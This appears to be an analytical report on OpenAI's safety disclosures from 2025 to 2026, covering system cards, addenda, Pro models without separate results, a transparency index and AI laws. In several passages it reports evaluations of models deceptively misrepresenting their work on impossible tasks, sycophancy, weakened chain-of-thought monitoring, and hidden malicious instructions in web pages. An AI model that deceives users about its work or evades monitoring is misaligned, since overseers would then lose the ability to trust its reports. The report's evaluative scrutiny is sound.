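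The hub also seems to have fallen behind OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-5 card reports tests for sycophancy, deception, and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material that a model reads. According to the tutorial, the hub had the same four groups of tests in February 2026 as when it opened. The tutorial is a summary and may have left something out. If it is complete, the hub still had no scores for sycophancy six months after OpenAI first published them, although sycophancy had embarrassed the company just before the hub opened.

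### What became of the page

By late May 2026, OpenAI was directing readers to its deployment safety site, where it collects its system cards and addenda, instead of the Safety Evaluations Hub. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' policy pages, captured OpenAI's main safety page on 24 and 28 May. Under the heading "Go deeper on safety", OpenAI invited readers to "Explore the deployment safety hub".

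OpenAI may have made the move some months earlier. The newest system card listed on the safety page was for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. In August, OpenAI reorganized the page and replaced its featured articles with more recent ones (ConductAtlas, 2026), but it added no newer cards to the list, although it had published several by then, including the one for GPT-5.5 Instant. The most likely explanation is that after February, OpenAI treated the deployment safety site as the main place for these documents. If so, the change began around the time the tutorial described the hub.

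The link was still there on 5 September 2026, when ConductAtlas found that OpenAI had shortened the visible list of cards and added a "Load more" button. None of the recorded passages mentions the Safety Evaluations Hub, though they don't cover the whole page. A 24 November 2026 copy of the home page of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site doesn't mention the hub either. OpenAI says there that the site is meant to share "how deployed models perform in evaluations" and what it does to improve over time, which is close to what it had said about the hub.

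OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it was closing the hub. It may have deleted the page, redirected visitors to the new site, or left the page online without linking to it prominently. What happened to the page matters most for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI published the results of that model's standard safety tests there. The unofficial copy preserves the explanations of the tests but none of the scores. If the official page is gone, developers who still use GPT-4.1 would have to rely on press reports such as eWeek's for those results.

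## Did the hub replace system cards?

The hub did not replace system cards. OpenAI had presented it as a supplement to them, and kept publishing cards after the hub opened. It published a full card for GPT-5, its next flagship, on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model. When OpenAI later updated a model, it often published an addendum with new scores and referred readers to the earlier card for the rest. These documents, more than the hub, let outsiders follow OpenAI's models from one version to the next.

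| Release | Release date | Document date | Delay | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none | system card |
| GPT-5 Instant, updated version | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 days | addendum |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | none | addendum |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | none | system card |
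| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | none | update, almost as long as a full card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | by 24 November 2026 | unknown | system card |
| GPT-6 Luna, October update | 29 October 2026 | by 24 November 2026 | unknown | addendum |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | unknown | by 24 November 2026 | unknown | addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |

24 November is only the date of the stored web page that lists the GPT-6 documents, so they may have appeared on the day of each release. Among the documents with known dates, only the October 2025 addendum came after the release it describes.

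### How an addendum differs from a card

GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. GPT-5.1 updated both models three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as before and mostly reports new scores.

| Subject | GPT-5 card | GPT-5.1 addendum |
|---|---|---|
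| Training data | types of source and filtering | not covered |
| Standard disallowed-content set | scores | dropped |
| Production Benchmarks | scores | repeated, with tests on mental health and emotional reliance added |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | scores | repeated |
| Sycophancy | scores | not covered |
| Instruction hierarchy | scores | not covered |
| Malicious instructions in web pages and tools | three tests | not covered |
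| Hallucinations | several tests | not covered |
| Deception | four tests | not covered |
| Severe risks | full assessment | conclusions only |

The repeated tests were useful to anyone deciding whether to switch models. The new reasoning model did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language, sexual content, and self-harm requests that included an image. The fast model did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every Production Benchmark, but slightly worse than the October version in four areas, including mental health.

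Before launch, OpenAI also tried the new models on a small share of ChatGPT users and estimated how often the models gave undesirable answers in sensitive conversations. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, the reasoning model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test but better with real users. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result from real users, but not in most of the others, because undesirable answers are rare and the trials were small. It said it would continue measuring after launch, but it didn't promise in the addendum to publish those measurements, which would have been ideal for a page of continuing results.

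Some of the omissions matter. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that its fast model had become worse at protecting secrets in its instructions and at obeying a system message when a user tried to override it. The company promised a fix, but neither of the next two addenda has a score for either behavior, so customers couldn't tell from them whether it had made one.

Sycophancy is another gap. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 Instant "more conversational", a change that could make a model more eager to please, but it didn't repeat the sycophancy test from the GPT-5 card. On that test, where lower scores are better, GPT-5's fast model had scored 0.052 and GPT-4o 0.145. The emotional reliance tests partly overlap with it but don't measure whether a model flatters people or agrees with their mistakes.

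The deception tests in the GPT-5 card had shown some of the largest gains. OpenAI gave its reasoning models tasks they could not complete and measured how often they misrepresented what they had done. With a broken browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 11%. When OpenAI removed the image that a question depended on, the figures were 87% and 9%. The addendum doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 kept these gains.

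Readers cannot check OpenAI's conclusions about severe risks from GPT-5.1. OpenAI continued to treat the model as "High" in biology and chemistry and kept the safeguards it had introduced for GPT-5. It concluded from tests of near-final versions that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching "High" in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but it published no scores. This short passage is still more than OpenAI had published about severe risks from GPT-4.1.

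An addendum like this would have suited GPT-4.1, since by OpenAI's account the model built on the safety work for GPT-4o, which already had a system card. A few pages of new scores and a paragraph on severe risks would have taken far less work than a full card. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model may explain why it didn't write a full card, but not why it didn't write an addendum.

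### The October 2025 addendum

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after the update on sensitive conversations that OpenAI released on 3 October. People had used the new version for 24 days before OpenAI published the comparison.

The most striking scores are for the older version, which OpenAI launched on 15 August. For the October update, the company created one test of conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and another on emotional reliance, and it ran both on the August version too. That version gave acceptable answers in only 27.3% of the mental health test and 50.7% of the emotional reliance test. OpenAI published these scores 73 days after the August version launched and 24 days after replacing it as the default. It could not have published them in August because the tests did not exist yet. It built the tests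 in response to a problem it was already fixing, so users learned how weak the model had been too late to do anything about it.

The October version scored 92.6% and 97.6% on the same mental health and emotional reliance tests. The share of bad answers fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated a smaller effect from the update, a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted.

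Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI chose the test cases. It picked ones that its existing models handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally safe models each fail in 10 of 100 conversations, but in different ones. On a test made up of the first model's 10 failures, the first model would score close to zero and the second close to 100%. The size of the improvement, like the scores themselves, may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

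Scores also rose on most of the older tests. In the Production Benchmarks, they rose in 12 of the 13 categories and fell only for extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had promised to work on two weak areas in particular. Between the August and October versions, the score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910, but the score for threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791. On requests that included images, OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.986 for the October version in all six categories.

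This is close to what the hub had promised. OpenAI ran the same tests on two versions of a model already in use and published the results side by side, even where the new version did worse. But the addendum was a single document, tied to an improvement that OpenAI also announced in a blog post, and the company set no date for the next one. A page updated on a schedule would also show changes that OpenAI did not want to announce. The addendum also contains no severe-risk assessment, not even the brief conclusions that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.1.

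A single addendum reporting good news would be weak evidence of a habit. The GPT-5.1 addendum makes the evidence stronger because it came out only 16 days later and reported several declines on release day.

### Longer documents in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is a full card, although the model belonged to the same series as GPT-5 and OpenAI called its overall approach to safeguards "similar" to its earlier one. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI introduced safeguards against "High" capability in cybersecurity, which may be why it received a full card instead of an addendum.

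The card includes many tests that were never in the hub's four families. For example, they measure whether the model accidentally deletes a user's work, whether it asks before taking risky actions on a computer, and whether its answers change in harmful ways with the sex that a user's name suggests. Another section covers the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI wants to detect bad behaviour by having a second model read this reasoning, so it tests how well this monitoring works.

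Monitoring worked somewhat less well for GPT-5.4 Thinking than for GPT-5's reasoning model, with large declines in two groups of tests. After reading examples, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline might come from faulty grading. It plans to leave both groups out of future cards until it has better versions. This may be the right decision, but readers can't check the examples, and until then the cards will have no results in the two areas where this model looked worst.

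OpenAI revised that section on 24 April 2026, 50 days after it first published the card, so a system card can change after launch. OpenAI dated the revision at the top of the section, which is more detail than the hub provided, but did not explain what it had changed.

OpenAI published much more for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 than for the October 2025 update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) came out on release day and covers two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. OpenAI reran its severe-risk tests on the new versions. In biology, for instance, each model exceeded OpenAI's indicative level on three of the four tests for "High" capability, which mostly concern problems in laboratory work. The document refers readers to the original GPT-5.6 card for details of the safeguards.

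OpenAI also published its first tests of how models treat users under 18. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in trials with real users and promised to investigate the difference. The launch-day document for this ordinary chatbot update included severe-risk scores and at least one clearly unfavourable result, while OpenAI had published nothing comparable for GPT-4.1, which was a new model.

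By then, a document's label no longer reliably indicated what it covered. OpenAI titled the GPT-5.6 document "August Updates" but called it a "system card" in the text, and it covers several times as many subjects as the October 2025 addendum.

Longer documents did not always include the tests that the hub had offered:

| Hub's family of tests | GPT-5 card | October 2025 addendum | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5.4 Thinking card | GPT-5.6 August update |
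|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jailbreaks | yes | yes | yes | yes, new test | yes, new test |
| Hallucinations | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Instruction hierarchy | yes | no | no | no | no |

The last row matters most to companies that build on OpenAI's models. Later documents contain related tests, such as whether a model ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email, but these do not replace the maths tutor and password tests. According to the tutorial, the hub still had those tests in February 2026. If OpenAI kept their results current, the hub had information at that time that the newest addenda lacked. If it didn't, customers had no recent official scores for one of the original four families.

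### The deployment safety site

It is unclear when OpenAI opened the deployment safety site. The earliest dated evidence of it is the link that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026. Documents on the site go back to at least August 2025, but they keep their original publication dates, so OpenAI may have added the older ones later.

The stored front page from November 2026 lists eight recent documents under the heading "Updates":

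- a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse;
- system cards for GPT-6 Cyber, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1;
- addenda for GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6.1 Terra and the update to GPT-6 Luna of 29 October;
- an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Half of the list therefore extends or updates earlier documents. GPT-6 Luna appears twice, which suggests that OpenAI documented two sets of changes to the model within about a month. This is closer to ongoing disclosure than anything the dated evidence shows for the hub.

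OpenAI was also publishing cards for systems that aren't frontier models, including an image classifier and an image generator. These products have their own risks, which OpenAI evidently considered reason enough to document them. The titles don't show how thorough the documents are, but the list is hard to reconcile with a general rule that only frontier models get their own cards.

On the hub, readers could choose a test and compare several models on it. The front page of the deployment safety site instead lists documents, each of which usually compares a new model with one or two predecessors. Comparing a current model with one from a year earlier may require opening several cards, whose scores may not be comparable. The cards give a better account of each release, but the hub was better suited to a developer choosing among all the models on sale.

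### Did GPT-4.1 ever get an entry?

GPT-4.1 does not appear among the eight documents on the front page, as expected for a model from April 2025. An older list, which ConductAtlas recorded from OpenAI's main safety page in August 2026, appears to run from newest to oldest. In it, the o3 and o4-mini card comes directly before an image generation addendum to the GPT-4o card. A GPT-4.1 card published at launch on 14 April 2025 should appear between these two, and one published with the ChatGPT release a month later should appear just above the o3 card. The list has no GPT-4.1 card in either place.

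The list is incomplete, since it has no entry for ChatGPT agent, so GPT-4.1's absence from it doesn't prove that the model had no system card. But no other evidence points to a GPT-4.1 card or addendum, so OpenAI most likely never published one.

The GPT-5 card does mention the GPT-4.1 family once, naming GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, as the predecessor of GPT-5's nano model. The card reports that the new nano model answered 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly and gave false answers to 31%. The table has no score for GPT-4.1 nano, although it has scores for o3 and o4-mini, the predecessors of the larger reasoning models.

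GPT-5's nano model also weakens the argument about frontier models. It was far from the most capable in its family, but OpenAI published results for it in a launch-day card, probably because the company was already writing one for the larger models. The GPT-4.1 family, which included a nano model, launched without a card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

At the end of 2025, outside researchers compared OpenAI's disclosures with those of its competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed in enough detail. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

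For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked companies to submit reports on their flagship models, then checked the answers and gave the companies a chance to clarify them. OpenAI was one of seven companies that submitted a report, and its report covered o3.

OpenAI scored about 35 points, compared with an average of just under 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the six companies that have taken part in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025.

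OpenAI scored 14 points lower than in 2024 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but this doesn't prove that its disclosure fell by that much. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators that year and made several of them harder to satisfy. The average score fell by 17 points, though Google lost only 6 and Anthropic 5 under the same rules. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including all but two of the things OpenAI disclosed, even though Anthropic had not submitted a report and the researchers had to gather its information themselves.

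OpenAI lost the most points for failing to disclose what goes into its models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives a reason for each score, awards the company one point out of 34 in this area, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose how much data or computing power it had used, and it earned no points for the model's size and architecture. Its system cards include a paragraph on training data that changes little from one card to the next, and this was too vague to earn a point.

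It did much better on safety testing. OpenAI earned points for listing the risks it considered, publishing test results at launch, describing its safeguards and showing how models behave with and without them. It lost points where outsiders would need more information to judge those tests:

- It had released some testing software, but this did not cover all the risk tests in the card, so others could not repeat them.
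- It named organisations that had tested o3 before release but not the terms of their work or any payments.
- It did not report how far the training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests.

The hub, which had only OpenAI's own results, would not have filled any of these gaps.

The scoring also shows how much OpenAI's public record depended on system cards. OpenAI earned 13 of the 30 points for the model and its release, and the evidence for eight of those points includes the o3 card. OpenAI's answers on those points refer repeatedly to the card and never to the hub, which had already opened. This is partly because o3's full card answered the questions.

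GPT-4.1 could not lower OpenAI's score, because the index scores each company on one flagship model. If the researchers had chosen GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have lost several of those eight points. To earn the point for risk tests, for example, a company must publish the results "concurrent with release", which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4.1.

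## Which releases still came without their own safety results?

After GPT-4.1, OpenAI published safety results for most of its main models, but not always for the most capable versions, which it sold as Pro models. A Pro model is a slower, more expensive version of an OpenAI reasoning model, meant for hard tasks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026.

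OpenAI had defended its treatment of GPT-4.1 partly by arguing that the model was weaker than o3. That argument did not apply to o3-pro, which Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'*, described as the most advanced model in o3's series. Instead, OpenAI wrote that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to the o3 system card. A commenter quoted this statement under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum. One news report, *OpenAI launches o3-pro model for high-stakes tasks*, gave the impression that the card covered o3-pro, but OpenAI had published it eight weeks earlier for o3 and o4-mini.

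### How a Pro model works

OpenAI gave no technical details of o3-pro at launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk*. Some observers thought o3-pro made several attempts at each prompt and settled on something like a consensus answer. OpenAI gave more detail about GPT-5 Pro two months later, describing it in the GPT-5 card as the GPT-5 reasoning model on a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means the model works on the same question several times at once before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it chooses among the attempts or combines them.

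Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. In practice the user gains less than this suggests, because the step that selects the final answer sometimes picks a wrong one and a model tends to repeat its errors.

o3-pro's gains were modest on many tests. *o3-pro*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the model 147 points on a general capabilities index, the same as an OpenAI model released on 16 April 2025, which is probably o3. On a test of understanding long stories, o3-pro scored 97% and the older model 89%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, o3-pro scored slightly lower, at 5% against 7%. Mowshowitz wrote in *o3 turns pro* that its answers were definitely better than o3's but often not worth the wait, and that it cost roughly ten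 times as much in the API.

### The LessWrong post

The post's main author, Parv Mahajan, and a co-author discovered the gap by accident. They were preparing a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping them, ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000 of the computing budget. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them. When Mahajan and the co-author looked for OpenAI's results to check this against, they found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro.

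They then found the same gap for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released it on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the card published that day was only for the Thinking model. Mahajan and the co-author argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. ("SOTA" in their title stands for "state of the art".) They supported this with scores that the three companies had published:

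| Test (scores in %) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 94.3 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 44.4 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4 | 58.7 | 53.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1 | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 85.9 | 89.3 | 84.0 |

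GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five rows, though by only a tenth of a point on GPQA Diamond. According to a note under the post, the companies may have given their models different tools, which weakens the comparison on two other rows. None of the tests measures biological or hacking skill directly. The authors inferred from these results that GPT-5.4 Pro would also lead on a virology test, but conceded that they had less evidence for programming.

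The table also has no column for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it shows that GPT-5.4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 14.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, but not how much of that lead came from the Pro setting. GPT-5.4 Thinking's card would have been a good guide to the Pro version if Thinking had scored 82%, but a poor one if it had scored 70%. The accidental LAB-Bench run is more relevant, but the post gives no score for GPT-5.2 Thinking either.

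The authors thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would apply to it too. They objected because the release set a precedent and because researchers would underestimate what AI could already do if they had no results for the strongest system on sale. They also guessed that OpenAI had tested the Pro version less thoroughly internally than the Thinking version, and said they would bet significant money on it.

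After readers commented, the authors added a prominent correction saying that Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, that other people had noticed this before them, and that a Pro model was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, rather than a separate model. They also accepted that "SOTA system" might have been a better phrase than "SOTA model". They kept their main complaint because the system as sold could do more than the model alone. OpenAI charged far more for the system and listed it as a separate model in the API.

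### Can the underlying model's card cover the Pro version?

As a LessWrong commenter reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning, a model is safe to release only if people can use it safely with any scaffolding, meaning the software that calls the model, gives it tools or picks among its answers. On that reasoning, the original tests already cover a Pro version, because it is the same model with scaffolding that OpenAI supplies. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI made the weaker claim that the reasoning model's results were "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5 Pro, and it did not repeat the safety tests on the Pro version.

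This argument has considerable merit. A customer who can pay for the Thinking model in the API can already send it the same question many times and ask a model to choose the best reply. The result would not be identical to Pro's, since OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning, but a determined attacker could still get much of the benefit if OpenAI withheld Pro. Some of OpenAI's tests also account for repeated attempts. For example, OpenAI counts a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A Pro model that made the same number of attempts could do no better, because it would also have to recognise which one had worked.

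But the argument holds only if OpenAI tested the underlying model with scaffolding as good as the Pro version's. OpenAI says in its system cards that it tries various kinds of scaffolding when it tests for severe risks, but that the results are a lower bound because other scaffolding or longer runs could reveal more capability. A Pro version involves both, so its scores could exceed the published ones. This matters most when a model is close to a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

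OpenAI accepted this point for GPT-5. It judged the reasoning model near the "High" threshold in biology and noted that parallel computation could raise some scores, so it ran its biological tests on GPT-5 Pro as well. It applied the safeguards for "High" capability to both versions as a precaution.

The same reasoning should have applied to o3-pro. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in April, so it did not have to apply the stricter safeguards. But in later results, o3 was about as close to the biology threshold as GPT-5. GPT-5's reasoning model beat o3 by one percentage point on a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures, and o3 had the best score on another test of practical laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, found the two broadly similar. OpenAI could not have made these comparisons in June, and o3-pro's modest gains elsewhere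 suggest it might have stayed below the threshold. Still, a separate biology test could more easily have changed OpenAI's safeguards for o3-pro than for any other Pro model in dispute. By contrast, OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to the o3-pro decision on different grounds. In a comment that LessWrong readers quoted, he pointed out that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". OpenAI had made the same argument in 2023. Brundage accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons to skip a full assessment, such as a lack of time before other launches, but thought the company should say so openly. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's results added to the charts in the card, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

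OpenAI did publish separate results for Operator, another product built on o3. Operator is an agent that uses a web browser for the user, and when OpenAI moved it from GPT-4o to o3, the company released a document with new test results and a list of safeguards. The two cases differ somewhat, because OpenAI had trained o3 further for Operator, including to resist malicious instructions on web pages, so the model's weights were no longer exactly o3's. An agent that acts on websites also has risks that a slower chatbot does not.

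On ordinary safety tests, repeated attempts could make a model safer or less safe. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to a certain request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the Pro version makes ten attempts and follows the majority, the user will almost never see the forbidden answer. If the selection step instead picks full answers over refusals, the user could see it almost 10% of the time, because one forbidden answer among the ten attempts would be enough. OpenAI probably trains its selection step to avoid this, and the effect may be small. But outsiders can't work out the effect from the underlying model's score without knowing how OpenAI selects answers.

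### What OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says near the beginning that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation, and that GPT-5.5's results are generally strong proxies for it. It adds that OpenAI tested the Pro version separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. The card included this explanation on launch day, 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 Pro launch. The explanation takes up only one paragraph and answers much of Brundage's complaint. It is unknown whether the LessWrong post influenced it.

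The separate results show that the proxies are imperfect. OpenAI gave three models a set of biochemistry problems to check for a large gain in knowledge from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting raised the score about five times as much as the move from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further only if the score jumped by 30% between models, so the gain was not alarming. The problems also test general knowledge that tends to accompany biological risk but does not directly create it.

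Another test covered the practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat, on which human experts had a consensus score of 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below this when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI mentioned the Pro score in a sentence but left it out of the chart. The difference in scores had little practical effect because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology. A similar result might have affected the rating of a model still below that level.

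Cybersecurity results for the Pro version were more limited. In OpenAI's test of attacking real weaknesses in web applications, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI reasonably skipped its professional hacking challenges for the Pro version, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. It also looked for signs of "Critical" capability, the level above "High", using setups that gave GPT-5.5 a great deal of computation. Those tests are more informative about the Pro version than ordinary runs would be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.5 before launch, found that performance kept improving with more computation, up to the limits it had set of 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

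The table of Production Benchmarks has no column for GPT-5.5 Pro. For everyday risks, OpenAI relied on the results of the underlying model.

### Two reasons for leaving out results

OpenAI gave different reasons for releasing GPT-4.1 and o3-pro without their own safety results. It cited GPT-4.1's lower capability and the underlying model that o3-pro shares with o3. Neither reason would have worked for the other release, because GPT-4.1 was a new model and o3-pro was meant to outperform o3. Together, the two reasons could exempt both weaker new models and stronger versions of existing ones.

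The argument for releasing Pro models without their own safety results is stronger for everyday safety. A customer who bought o3-pro could look up how often o3 made up facts or could be jailbroken and expect roughly similar behaviour, while a developer who bought access to GPT-4.1 on launch day had no such results. For severe risks, the argument for GPT-4.1 is stronger, because a weaker model usually adds less danger than a stronger one. A Pro version may be the most capable system OpenAI sells, and if the company tests only the underlying model, nobody has measured the Pro version's extra capability.

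A smaller GPT-5 model, though, did better than a larger one at some dangerous tasks, as o4-mini had done compared with o3. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested its models on simulated attacks on computer networks. Without hints, GPT-5's main reasoning model completed none, but the smaller mini version completed one attack in two of 30 tries. With hints, the mini version was the first model to complete an attack on an imitation online shop. OpenAI said this was probably because the main model usually stopped sooner. It concluded that the mini version still posed no significant cyber risk, but learned this only by testing it.

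### Other releases up to November 2026

The table covers the Pro models and some of the smaller models and updates that OpenAI could most easily have left undocumented.

| Release | Date | Published safety information |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | reference to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 August 2025 | explanation and biology tests in the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 7 August 2025 | results in the GPT-5 card |
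| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | none that the LessWrong authors could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none that the LessWrong authors could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | explanation and a few results in the GPT-5.5 card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | own card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, updated version | 28 May 2026 | none mentioned in the release notes |
| GPT-6 Luna | by 29 October 2026 | own card and an addendum |
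| GPT-6.1 Terra | by 24 November 2026 | addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |

OpenAI's safety documents covered its faster and smaller models fairly well. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* is for the first of the company's quick-answering Instant models that it treated as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI evidently thought that its faster models needed a severe-risk assessment as well as its slower reasoning models. The title of an addendum on OpenAI's deployment safety site shows that GPT-6 Luna, which shares its name with the smaller GPT-5.6 model, had its own card. OpenAI also included GPT-5 nano, a developer-only model, in the GPT-5 card.

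Safety results for minor updates are harder to find. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to make its answers easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation. The release notes entry includes no safety scores or reference to a document containing them, although OpenAI may have published one elsewhere. The entry for GPT-4.1 a year earlier had at least directed readers to the hub. Changes in style can matter for safety, since the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also made the model more agreeable to talk to.

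None of the eight documents on the site's front page in November 2026 was specifically about a Pro model. OpenAI may have put any Pro results in the underlying model's card, as it did for GPT-5.5, so the lack of a separate document doesn't show that the results were missing.

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps. Mahajan and the co-author proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to maintain ready-made tests, run them whenever a company released a major model without a substantial card, and publish the results. The tests would cover biology, virology, attacks on software and general misbehaviour. They expected cost to be the main obstacle, and their own $6,000 mistake shows how quickly the bill for a Pro model can grow. The team would also be limited to testing the public version after release, with its safeguards on. One commenter doubted that voluntary measures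 would be enough and wrote that requiring safety tests by law was "almost certainly the only way".

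## Would the law now require a report for a model like GPT-4.1?

By late 2026, the law required some of what OpenAI had promised voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. In August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws would clearly have made OpenAI publish safety results for a model like GPT-4.1. California and New York require a public report only for models trained with an extremely large amount of computation, and GPT-4.1 may have been below their threshold. The EU's rules almost certainly cover such a model, but most of the information they require goes to regulators and business customers.

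GPT-4.1 came out before any of these duties applied, so the useful test is how the laws would treat an identical new model.

### How much computation did GPT-4.1 take?

All three laws use thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI has not disclosed this number for GPT-4.1. Epoch AI lists the model among 33 that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), but it gives no figure and calls the entry "speculative". It reasons that GPT-4.1 performed better than GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had more hardware by then. The first reason is weak, since GPT-4.5 did better on several of the tests in OpenAI's launch post.

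Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. It worked out how test scores rise with computation in models whose computation is known, then used that relationship to estimate the computation of other models from their scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the model is above the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

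Another Epoch AI estimate, of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5, supports this. Epoch AI assumed that training took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40% of its maximum, even the smallest cluster and the shortest time give 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and it has more information about that model than about GPT-4.1.

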